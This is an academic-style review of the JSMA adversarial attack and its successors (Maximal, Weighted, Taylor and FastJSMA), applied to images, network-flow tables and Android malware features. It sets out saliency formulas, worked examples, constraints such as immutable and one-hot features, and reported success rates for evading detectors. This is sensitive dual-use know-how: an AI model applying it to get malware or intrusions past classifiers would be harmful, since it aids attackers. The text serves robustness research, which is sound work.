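# Saliency-map attacks on data with immutable and distribution-constrained features: JSMA and its successors

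## What the attack changes, and why a table is not an image

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is a method for making a neural network misclassify an input by changing a small number of its features. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits, where each feature is the brightness of one pixel and can take any value from black to white. Many other classifiers that an attacker might target take rows of a table as input. A network intrusion detection system classifies summaries of connections, known as flows, and a bank's model classifies loan applications. Tables like these impose restrictions that pixels do not, because the attacker cannot change some entries, some entries depend on others, and many combinations of values never occur. Researchers have adapted JSMA to such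 data several times since 2015 and have reached different conclusions about whether the restrictions protect a model.

### Scores, derivatives and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a record as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. In a neural network, the last layer outputs raw scores called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which users treat as probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The prediction is the class with the highest probability.

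An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually while staying close to the original. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must reach a class the attacker chose in advance. The targeted attack is harder when the classes are ten digits, but the two are equivalent when the only classes are benign and malicious.

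JSMA is a white-box attack. It assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data. This is a generous assumption for an intruder facing a company's private detector, and elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) call such knowledge highly improbable in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Researchers assume it anyway, partly because it gives the worst case and partly because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute on similar data, run the white-box attack on it, and send the resulting examples to the real target, which often makes the same mistake.

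Full knowledge of the network lets the attacker compute its Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues also call the forward derivative. It is a table holding the derivative of every output with respect to every input feature:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $F_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $x_i$ is feature $i$, so each entry is the rate at which one class's score changes as one feature increases. Training uses derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

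A toy network in the same paper shows why this is useful. The researchers trained it to compute the logical AND of two inputs, counting any input below one half as 0. At the point (1, 0.37) the output was 0.11, and at (1, 0.43) it was 0.95, although the correct answer is 0 at both points. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes near these points and is nearly flat wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker who can see the derivative knows where a small change to the input will greatly change the output. JSMA condenses the Jacobian into a saliency map, which scores each feature by how strongly changing it moves the model towards the class the attacker wants. It then alters the top-scoring features and repeats the process.

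The definition doesn't specify whether $F$ means the probabilities or the logits. The 2015 paper describes the output as a vector of class probabilities, while the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the original attack used the logits. The two give different Jacobians. Probabilities add up to 1, so a feature change that raises one class's probability must lower the combined probability of the others by the same amount, but logits don't have this constraint.

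### How large is a change?

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three measures commonly used for how far an altered record lies from the original. The l0 distance is the number of features changed. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature.

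An invented flow record has four features. Duration, bytes sent and packets sent are each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the fourth is a flag that is either 0 or 1. Here are two ways to alter the record.

| Record | Duration | Bytes | Packets | Flag | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | – | – | – |
| One large change | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
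| Four small changes | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The bottom row is the closer of the two by both l2 and l-infinity, but it is invalid because a flag cannot be one-tenth set. In images, these distances roughly approximate what a human eye would notice, and a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. People don't look at flow records that way. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) chose l0 for this reason, and also because an attacker on a network controls only some features and an attack that changes few features has fewer chances to break a rule. Because l0 only counts changed features, it also avoids comparing units. The l2 distance depends on how many seconds of duration are treated as equal to one flag, which in practice comes from whatever scaling the analyst applied.

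An attack that changes few features may still change what the input means. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". This changes only one feature, but a bank that then refuses the loan has made no error.

The usual comparison attack in this literature is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack using only first derivatives. PGD starts from a random point near the original and moves each feature by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the model's loss $L$ (its error on the correct class $y$). It then pulls the result back inside a size limit $S$ around the original, and repeats: $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}(x^t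 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)))$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Pi$ is the operation that pulls the result back. Because PGD moves nearly every feature at once, it tends to produce records like the bottom row of the table, whereas JSMA produces records like the row above.

### Four kinds of limit

Neural networks need numerical inputs, so a column of words such as "protocol" has to be converted. The standard method is one-hot encoding, which replaces the column with one yes-or-no column per category. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a protocol field with the values TCP, UDP and ICMP. The field becomes three columns whose values must always add up to 1 for each flow, so a TCP flow is encoded as (1, 0, 0).

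An attack built for images does not enforce that rule. If PGD with a step of 0.1 lowers the TCP column and raises the other two, the result is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is not a valid encoding of any protocol. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) describes the same failure in the fast gradient sign method, the single-step version of PGD, which gives binary features in-between values and activates several categories at once. One-hot encoding also complicates the l0 count, because switching from TCP to UDP changes one value in the original table but two in the encoded one.

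Some features are immutable, either because the attacker cannot change them or because changing them would defeat the purpose of the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy point to the number of packets the target sends back, which the target's own behaviour determines. The attacker can rewrite the destination address, but the malicious traffic would then go to another machine.

Every column also has a type and a range. A packet count is a whole number and never negative, and *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) gives 64 kilobytes as the most a TCP packet can hold. An attack can satisfy such limits by rounding and clipping each column separately.

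Relations between features are harder to handle, because values that are valid individually may be impossible together. TCP flags occur only in TCP flows, so a record with the UDP column set and a TCP flag raised describes impossible traffic. A rule like this, which every real record obeys, is called a domain constraint. Some domain constraints are numerical. For example, an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions if the number of packets stays the same.

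A record can satisfy all of these limits and still look odd. Suppose that every domain-name lookup in a dataset used UDP. The protocol also permits lookups over TCP, so an altered record showing one would be legal but unlike any lookup the defender has logged. Closeness to the observed data is a matter of degree, whereas the other limits are either met or violated. This distinction becomes less clear when researchers infer their rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their procedure could forbid combinations that are permissible but absent from the dataset.

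An attacker who breaks a constraint risks having the altered record rejected. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that a system could discard any record that could not occur naturally, without needing a better classifier. Counting such records as successes also distorts research, because the success rate then doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is. Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks, including JSMA and PGD, on NSL-KDD, a widely used table of labelled network connections, and found invalid rates (the share of altered records that break at least one constraint) as high as 80.3%.

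### Restricting the step or repairing the record

The feasible set contains every record that satisfies the immutability, type, range and relation rules in force. Since immutable features keep their original values, each record under attack has its own feasible set. A feasible record need not be close to the data unless a rule requires it, for example by limiting each feature to a range of typical values.

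Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation with the rules attached. For a target class $t$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\max_{i \neq t} h_i(x+\delta) - h_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } \delta \models \Omega$$

where $h_i$ is the model's score for class $i$ and $\Omega$ is the collection of constraints that $\delta$ has to satisfy. The expression is the best rival's score minus the target's, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. How to keep $\delta$ within $\Omega$ is left open, and attacks have gone about it in two ways.

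An attack can restrict each step by keeping a search domain, the set of features it is still allowed to change. The domain excludes immutable features from the start, and the attack removes others as its earlier choices rule them out. The record then never leaves the feasible set, but the attack also cannot pass through invalid records to reach valid ones. For example, switching protocol from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) one column at a time means going through either (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), which are both invalid. An attack that keeps the record valid after every edit must therefore change both columns together to switch protocol.

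The alternative is projection, which means attacking first and then moving the invalid record into the feasible set. It works with any attack, but the repair does not use the classifier unless it is designed to. For example, the nearest valid version of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) is (1, 0, 0), the original value, so projection undoes any misclassification that depended on those fractions.

"Projection" is used in more than one sense. In PGD, it normally pulls a record back within a size limit and does nothing to keep TCP flags valid, as Sheatsley and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2021 paper. In principle, one projection can do both. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a PGD that projects at every step onto a region defined by both the size limit and the domain constraints. This is simple for ranges but much harder for if-then rules between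 columns. Grini and colleagues use "projecting" for a procedure that rounds binary fields and then discards any record that still breaks a rule. Filtering is a harsher test than repair, because a discarded record counts as a failure even when a valid and equally deceptive record is very close to it.

### A valid row and a real connection

An intruder sends packets, and the defender's software turns them into features, so an attacker who finds a row that breaks no rule still needs packets that produce it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this conversion the feature mapping and point out that in most cases it cannot be inverted, because several objects may share one feature vector and some vectors correspond to no object. They distinguish feature-space attacks, which edit the row, from problem-space attacks, which edit the packet, program or document itself.

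An attacker can raise a flow's "maximum packet length" by padding one packet, but this also raises the flow's total bytes and average packet length. These side-effect features may push the classifier's score in either direction. The altered traffic must also still work as an attack. elShehaby and Matrawy note that receiving machines drop packets with faulty headers, and that editing the payload of an SQL injection (an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request) will probably stop it from working. They conclude that feature-space attacks on intrusion detectors are highly impractical, since an outsider has no access to the row of features.

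That conclusion does not hold in every domain. On a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues built working malicious apps that evaded a well-known detector, taking minutes per app. However, they did this by transplanting code between programs, rather than by editing feature vectors without ensuring that a real app could match them.

Recent work on network data often acknowledges the gap between altering flow features and generating real traffic. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, alter flow features without applying protocol rules. They present the result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that anyone could generate the traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) imposes constraints to exclude values such as negative byte counts, but acknowledges that a real attacker may still be unable to produce the remaining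 flows.

Feature-space results are therefore better at showing that a model is safe than that it is vulnerable. If a classifier is correct on every row of a feasible set that covers all real traffic, it is safe from real traffic too. An attack that succeeds inside the set shows that the model errs on some valid row, but an attacker would still have to build packets that produce that row. Showing that a model is safe is hard, however, because no experiment tries every row. As Carlini and Wagner stress, attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, and if the attack was weak, the bound may tell us very little.

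## The original attack, 2015, and its image variants

JSMA works in rounds and never undoes a change. The attacker chooses a target class $t$, a step $\theta$ that the attack adds to each feature it selects, and a distortion limit $\Upsilon$ on the share of features the attack may change.

### One round of the attack

The search domain $\Gamma$ starts as a list of every feature. A round begins with the Jacobian, from which the attack calculates a saliency score for each feature in $\Gamma$. Papernot and colleagues define the score for increasing feature $i$ as

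$$S^+_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ or } \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\ \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line rules out any feature whose increase would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Each remaining feature's score is the product of its effects on these two outputs, so the score is close to zero if either effect is very small, however large the other is.

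Attacks that decrease features use a second map, which reverses both inequalities:

$$S^-_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \text{ or } \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} < 0 \\ \left| \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \right| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack then moves the top-scoring feature by $\theta$. If the feature is saturated (at the end of its range, which is 0 or 1 for a pixel), the attack drops it from $\Gamma$. The rounds continue until the network predicts $t$, the attack reaches the distortion limit, or $\Gamma$ is empty.

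Here is one round for an invented classifier with four features, using derivatives of the logits.

| Feature | Target derivative | Sum of the other derivatives | Increasing score | Decreasing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | -0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | -0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |

The increasing attack raises feature 1. It rejects feature 2 because raising it would lower the target's logit. Raising feature 3 would increase the target's logit more than raising feature 4, but it would also raise the other logits, so feature 3 scores zero. Lowering feature 2 would score 0.20, more than three times the best increase, but this version of the attack does not evaluate decreases.

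With $\theta = 1$, a single step raises feature 1 to its maximum, and the attack removes it from the search domain. The attack then recomputes all the derivatives, which change as the input moves, so feature 4 isn't necessarily next.

### Why it searches pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels passed both sign conditions. They therefore scored pixels in pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels before checking the signs. For a pair $(p, q)$,

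$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

and the increasing attack picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$ among those with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$. It then raises both pixels.

When pixels are scored in pairs, one can offset a small flaw in the other. In the 2015 paper's example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, while the second has -0.5 and -6. Neither pixel qualifies on its own, but together they have a target derivative of 4.5 and a sum of -5.9 for the other classes, which gives a score of 26.55. In the four-feature example, the best pair to increase is 1 and 4, with a score of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Feature 3 also becomes usable again, with a score of 0.06 when paired with feature 4.

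However, searching over pairs takes a lot of computation, because a digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 possible pairs and the attack has to compare them in every round. Larger groups would allow more compensation of this kind, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with group size.

### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above work with either logits or softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used the logits in their experiments because the softmax produces extreme derivative values and the logits gave better results. Carlini and Wagner call this version JSMA-Z and the version that uses probabilities JSMA-F. They report that Papernot and colleagues switched to JSMA-F when attacking networks protected by defensive distillation.

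The switch changes the attack more than the formulas suggest. Because probabilities add up to 1, their derivatives with respect to any feature add up to 0:

$$\sum_j F_j(x) = 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

Any feature that meets the condition on the target therefore also meets the condition on the other classes, and its score becomes $(\partial F_t / \partial x_i)^2$. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the map ranks these features by their target derivative. The pair search is also unnecessary, because the best pair is always the two features with the largest target derivatives, and sorting the features finds them.

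With logits, the condition on the other classes does reject features, and sometimes it rejects useful ones. Suppose the four-feature example is a detector with two classes and the target is "benign". Raising feature 3 increases the benign logit at a rate of 0.20 and the malicious logit at a rate of 0.10, so benign gains ground. The derivative of the benign probability reflects this:

$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} = F_t(1-F_t)\left(\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial Z_o}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

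where $Z_t$ is the target's logit and $Z_o$ is the other class's. The differences in brackets are 0.50 for feature 1, 0.40 for feature 4 and 0.10 for feature 3. An attack using probabilities would treat all three as worth raising, while the single-feature attack on logits would leave out feature 3.

The factor $F_t(1-F_t)$ is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But when the network is very confident, the factor is so small that a computer may round every derivative to zero. Defensive distillation has this effect. It trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature during training and resetting the temperature to 1 afterwards. Training at a temperature of 100 brings the derivatives of the network's probabilities close to zero.

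*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) tested both versions on such a network trained on handwritten digits. The increasing attack succeeded on 0.1% of images with probabilities and on 100% with logits. On a network distilled at a temperature of 1, which gives no such protection, both versions always succeeded, but the attack changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. The lower pixel count with probabilities appears to conflict with the 2015 claim that logits work better, although Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target class for each image. A paper that reports results for "JSMA" without naming the layer could have used either version, and the two can differ greatly in efficiency.

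### The MNIST test

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. Their classifier, a version of the early convolutional network LeNet, labelled 99.41% of the test images correctly. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the classifier label each one as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in total. The step was $\theta = 1$, so every chosen pixel went straight to full brightness. The distortion limit was 14.5%, which allows up to 112 changed pixels over 56 rounds.

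The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. Each took less than a second. The decreasing version succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, though its successes changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). The researchers suggest that removing bright pixels also removes information the network needs to recognise any digit.

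With the increasing attack, 1 and 7 were the hardest digits to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably because a 1 has few bright pixels, and an attack that can only brighten pixels cannot erase the rest of the original digit.

People on an online work platform also read the digits. They named 95.3% of the unaltered images correctly, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of those above that level. The distortion limit therefore has a meaning for images, because a picture altered beyond it may no longer show the original digit.

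In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA on a similar LeNet with the same distortion limit and succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts on test images, compared with the 97% reported in 2015. They attribute the difference to a better network. Its test accuracy was 99.49%, hardly above the 2015 figure, but its training accuracy was 99.98% compared with 98.93%. When they trained a second, less accurate LeNet, JSMA's success rate rose to 96.7% on the first 1,000 test images. The same attack's success rate can therefore differ by about ten points between networks of nearly the same design and accuracy, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

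### Maximal JSMA: any class, either direction

Wiyatno and Xu removed two choices that the original attack leaves to the attacker. Their non-targeted version needs no target class, because it lowers the score of the true class and stops at any wrong prediction. Maximal JSMA also removes the choice between increasing and decreasing features. In each round, it scores every pair of features for every class in both directions and makes the best-scoring change. It records earlier changes so that it doesn't raise a feature and then lower it again. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues applied a score that covers both directions to constrained data.

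*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review that also presents Maximal JSMA, reports that on MNIST the original attack changed 34.8 pixels on average and Maximal JSMA changed 14.9, or 1.9% of the image. Much of this gap probably comes from Maximal JSMA's freedom to end up in any wrong class. The two were close in the 2018 paper, which counted only the original attack's easiest target on each image. On networks distilled at a temperature of 1, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on MNIST, compared with 17.9 for the increasing attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it did worse, with 19.1 changes compared with 15.5. An attack that always takes the best-looking next step can do worse with more options, because that step may not lead to the fewest changes overall.

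Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, with $\theta = 0.1$ and no feature moving by more than 0.5. Maximal JSMA then changed about twice as many MNIST pixels (31.5), but the l2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The attack's success rate dropped from 100% to 98.2%.

For a model with two classes, where targeted and non-targeted attacks are equivalent, the only new option is the choice of direction.

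### Weighted and Taylor JSMA: better scores

Combey and colleagues kept the algorithm but changed the score. Their complaint was that JSMA on logits treats all the non-target classes alike, even those whose probability is already zero. They start from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log F_t = (1-F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

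The logit of each non-target class is weighted here in proportion to the class's probability $F_k$. Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) uses the same weights in the saliency map, replacing the plain sum $\sum_{k \neq t} \partial Z_k/\partial x_i$ with $\sum_{k \neq t} F_k\, \partial Z_k/\partial x_i$ in both the sign condition and the score.

For example, suppose a network gives its current prediction a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, one other class 0.01 and the remaining classes 0. Raising some feature increases the target's logit at a rate of 0.1 and the current prediction's at 0.5, and lowers the logit of one of the zero-probability classes at a rate of 1. The plain sum over the non-target classes is -0.5, so JSMA accepts the feature and scores it 0.05. But the target's probability would fall, because the only class whose logit decreases already has zero probability. The weighted sum is positive,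 at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so WJSMA rejects the feature.

Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) also accounts for how far a feature can still move by multiplying each derivative by $\theta_{\max} - x_i$, the distance from the feature's current value to its maximum. A bright pixel may have a large derivative but little room to become brighter. If two pixels have equal weighted scores and values of 0.9 and 0.2, TJSMA scores the darker one 64 times higher, because the distance appears in both factors of the product.

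Combey and colleagues ran all three attacks on test images that the networks had classified correctly, allowing 56 rounds each time.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

Both variants were also faster because they needed fewer rounds, but they still changed more features than necessary. An l0 attack by Carlini and Wagner, which solves an optimisation problem instead of choosing features greedily, succeeded on 99.89% of attempts on a small CIFAR-10 sample and changed 24.97 features on average. It took about an hour and a half to make nine examples from one image, compared with 100 seconds for the new variants. The number of features JSMA changes is therefore an upper estimate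 of how many an attacker needs to change, and the true minimum can be much lower.

The improvement from weighting may not carry over to tabular data with two classes. With only one rival class, WJSMA multiplies every feature's score by the same probability, so it ranks the features in the same order as JSMA on logits. TJSMA can still rank them differently because it also weights each feature by how far it can still change, which varies between features.

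### FastJSMA: the same idea on large images

All of these variants still need a lot of computation. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the work in each round at $O(M^2 N)$ for $M$ pixels and $N$ classes, because the attack compares all pairs of pixels and needs derivatives for every class. A 224 × 224 image, the size the paper uses for ImageNet, has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

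FastJSMA is a non-targeted attack that replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. It builds two artificial labels by editing the network's output and takes the gradient of the loss towards each. Both labels lower the current class. The first can also raise a chosen alternative, and the second raises all the other classes. The attack rescales and adds the gradients, filters out weak pixels, and then changes one pixel at a time, choosing the strongest. It tries several likely alternative classes, about $\sqrt{N}$ of them on the larger datasets, and stops when one works.

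| Dataset | Attack | Success | Time per image (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 |
| CIFAR-10 | WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 |

The success rates are lower than in the 2020 tests partly because Gao and colleagues allowed only 8 changed pixels on CIFAR-10. With 50 pixels, FastJSMA reached 69.5%. It matched JSMA while taking 2.9% as long, but WJSMA remained clearly more successful on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory, so their success rates can't be compared with FastJSMA's.

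The formulas don't support Gao and colleagues' description of the combined gradients as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's saliency map. JSMA checks the signs of two derivatives and multiplies them, whereas FastJSMA adds two gradients without a sign condition. A feature with one strong helpful effect and one weak harmful effect scores zero in JSMA but can still rank highly in FastJSMA. The two attacks had similar success rates in experiments on CIFAR-10, but they may select quite different pixels.

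Speed matters much less for tables. A table with 100 encoded columns has only 4,950 column pairs, and a two-class model needs two gradients for its full Jacobian.

### What happens on a table

All these attacks treat any combination of pixel values as a legitimate image. WJSMA and TJSMA clip all features to the same minimum and maximum. Maximal JSMA does the same and can also cap how far each feature moves from its original value, while FastJSMA limits the number of changed pixels. None of them has rules for feature types, immutable features or relations between columns.

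The original algorithm can still handle immutable features if the attacker removes them from the search domain $\Gamma$ at the start, without changing anything else. If feature 1 in the earlier example were immutable, the single-feature attack would raise feature 4 instead, and the pair attack would raise features 3 and 4. The same change works for Maximal, Weighted and Taylor JSMA, which all keep a search domain. FastJSMA ranks every pixel in one array, so the attacker would have to mask the immutable entries before the algorithm chooses which pixels to change.

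This edit doesn't ensure that the changes to the remaining features make sense. A step of $\theta = 1$ suits a yes-or-no flag, which goes from 0 to 1, but it raises a scaled packet count to the largest value on the scale. A step of 0.1 would change the packet count less but would leave the flag at an impossible 0.1.

One-hot columns cause a more basic problem, because none of these attacks can lower the TCP column and raise the UDP column in the same step. JSMA searches for pairs of features but moves both in the same direction. Maximal JSMA can choose either direction in each round, but it also moves both features that way.

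## 2016 to 2019: features that may only be added, or only changed together

An attack can avoid breaking the relations between features by changing only features that are unrelated to others. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues took this approach in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), which adapted JSMA to Android malware. They used DREBIN, a dataset of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. It describes each app with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for internet access. Nearly all of these features are 0 for any given app, and the average malicious app has only 62 set to 1.

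### Twenty additions at most

Grosse and colleagues let the attack add features to an app, changing a 0 to a 1, but never remove them, because a removal could disable the app. They also restricted it to features from the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and the permissions it requests, because an extra declaration there does not interfere with the app's code. This left about 234,000 features that the attack could add. They allowed at most 20 additions, so that an app of average size would still have an unremarkable number of features.

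In each round, the attack picks

$$i = \arg\max_{j \in I,\; x_j = 0} \frac{\partial F_{\text{benign}}(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

where $I$ is the set of manifest features and $F_{\text{benign}}$ is the probability that the app is benign. It sets that feature to 1 and recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the network predicts "benign", when it has added 20 features, or when no remaining feature has a positive derivative. The formula is simpler than the 2015 saliency map because the outputs are probabilities, which make the second sign condition and the search over pairs unnecessary.

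A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but this attack always changes a feature from 0 to 1. Grosse and colleagues point out that the gradient may change between those values. The 2015 attack had the same risk because it used a step of $\theta = 1$, although it could have used a smaller step on images.

They attacked 35 networks with one to four hidden layers. The networks also differed in how much of each training batch was malware, from 10% to 50%. The success rates count only malware that the network had detected before the attack. These five networks show the spread:

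| Neurons per hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Success | Features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.48 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 55.88% | 16.12 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 78.28% | 10.99 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.79 |

Grosse and colleagues summarise the results as 60% to 80%, leaving out the extremes. Elsewhere they give the minimum as 50%, which doesn't match their lowest result of 35.31%. The top two networks in the table differ only in their training mix, yet their success rates are 28 points apart. A success rate for JSMA on DREBIN therefore means little unless the network is specified.

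Defences helped less than they had on images. Distillation lowered the success rate to 38.5% at best, compared with about 5% in earlier work on images. Because this attack uses probabilities, part of that drop may come from derivatives too small to use rather than from a better detector. Retraining one network on 100 altered samples reduced the attack's success from 73% to 67%, but retraining on 250 raised it to 79%.

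### The 2019 replication

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) reran the add-only attack with a limit of 25 changes. To save memory, they kept only the 500 DREBIN features that best separated the two classes on a statistical test. Their second dataset, APDS, lists the permissions of 398 Android apps, half of them malicious.

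| Dataset | Features | Evasion without an attack | Evasion with the attack | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, reduced | 500 | 5.6% | 32.8% | 1.89 |
| APDS | 330 | 11.7% | 100% | 13.57 |

These evasion rates include malware that the network missed even before the attack, which Grosse and colleagues excluded. Without it, the DREBIN figure falls to about 29%. The figure is approximate because the paper's tables give the detector's original miss rate on DREBIN inconsistently, as 1%, 5% and 10%.

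Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that feature selection left the attack with fewer features to use on DREBIN. That explanation is hard to reconcile with APDS, which has even fewer features. Grosse and colleagues also found that removing features usually made a network easier to fool, because each remaining feature had more influence on the result. The proportion of malware doesn't explain the gap either. Only about 4% of DREBIN apps are malicious, and in the 2016 tests, networks trained with less malware were generally easier to fool.

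If the failed attempts on DREBIN had all used 25 changes and been included in the average, it would have been above 16 rather than 1.89. Either the average leaves them out or most of them stopped early. Under the 2016 algorithm, an attempt stops early when no remaining feature has a positive derivative. That could mean that no addition would have helped, or that the network was so confident that its derivatives had rounded to zero. The small size of APDS probably matters as well. Its training set had only about 224 apps, so the network may have learned a poor boundary between the classes, and the 100% success rate comes from about 50 malicious apps in the test set. These explanations are inferences, since the published figures don't separate the causes.

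The add-only rule does not seem to have limited the attack on DREBIN. Podschwadt and Takabi also tested attacks that could remove features. Removing features alone gave 25.4% evasion, and alternating between removals and additions gave 27.0%, both lower than additions alone. This is not conclusive, because Maximal JSMA also did worse on colour photographs when it had more options. Adding features at random achieved only 6.0%, barely more than the 5.6% without an attack, which shows that the derivatives were essential.

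### The safe-space objection

Sheatsley and colleagues objected in 2021 that such attacks exploit "safe-spaces", meaning regions chosen so that no domain constraint applies. Patrick McDaniel is an author of both this paper and the 2016 one. The objection is easiest to see from the feasible set. Under the add-only rule, an altered app $x'$ is valid if

$$x'_j \in \{x_j, 1\} \text{ for } j \in I, \qquad x'_j = x_j \text{ for } j \notin I$$

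and it has at most 20 additions. Apart from that overall limit, whether the attack may change one feature never depends on the value of another. The problem is therefore like attacking an image in which most pixels are frozen and the rest can only get brighter. JSMA can handle this with a smaller search domain, so its success doesn't show what would happen if changing one feature forced changes in others. Sheatsley and colleagues ask what an attacker could do in a domain that has no safe space.

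However, a safe space may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one version of a malicious app that the detector misses. If the safe space contains one, stricter rules outside it don't protect the detector. In the 2016 tests, it contained one for most of the malware on most networks. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks on manifest features alone, so that the attacker could add any feature the network used, the success rate reached 99% in the worst case. The objection therefore doesn't make the Android detectors any safer, though it is a good reason not to generalise from these results to data with related features.

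A failed attack within the safe space is weaker evidence, because valid altered apps may exist outside it. The successes also depend on the assumption that extra declarations are harmless. Grosse and colleagues measured evasion on feature vectors and reported no tests of modified apps.

### Network data without rules

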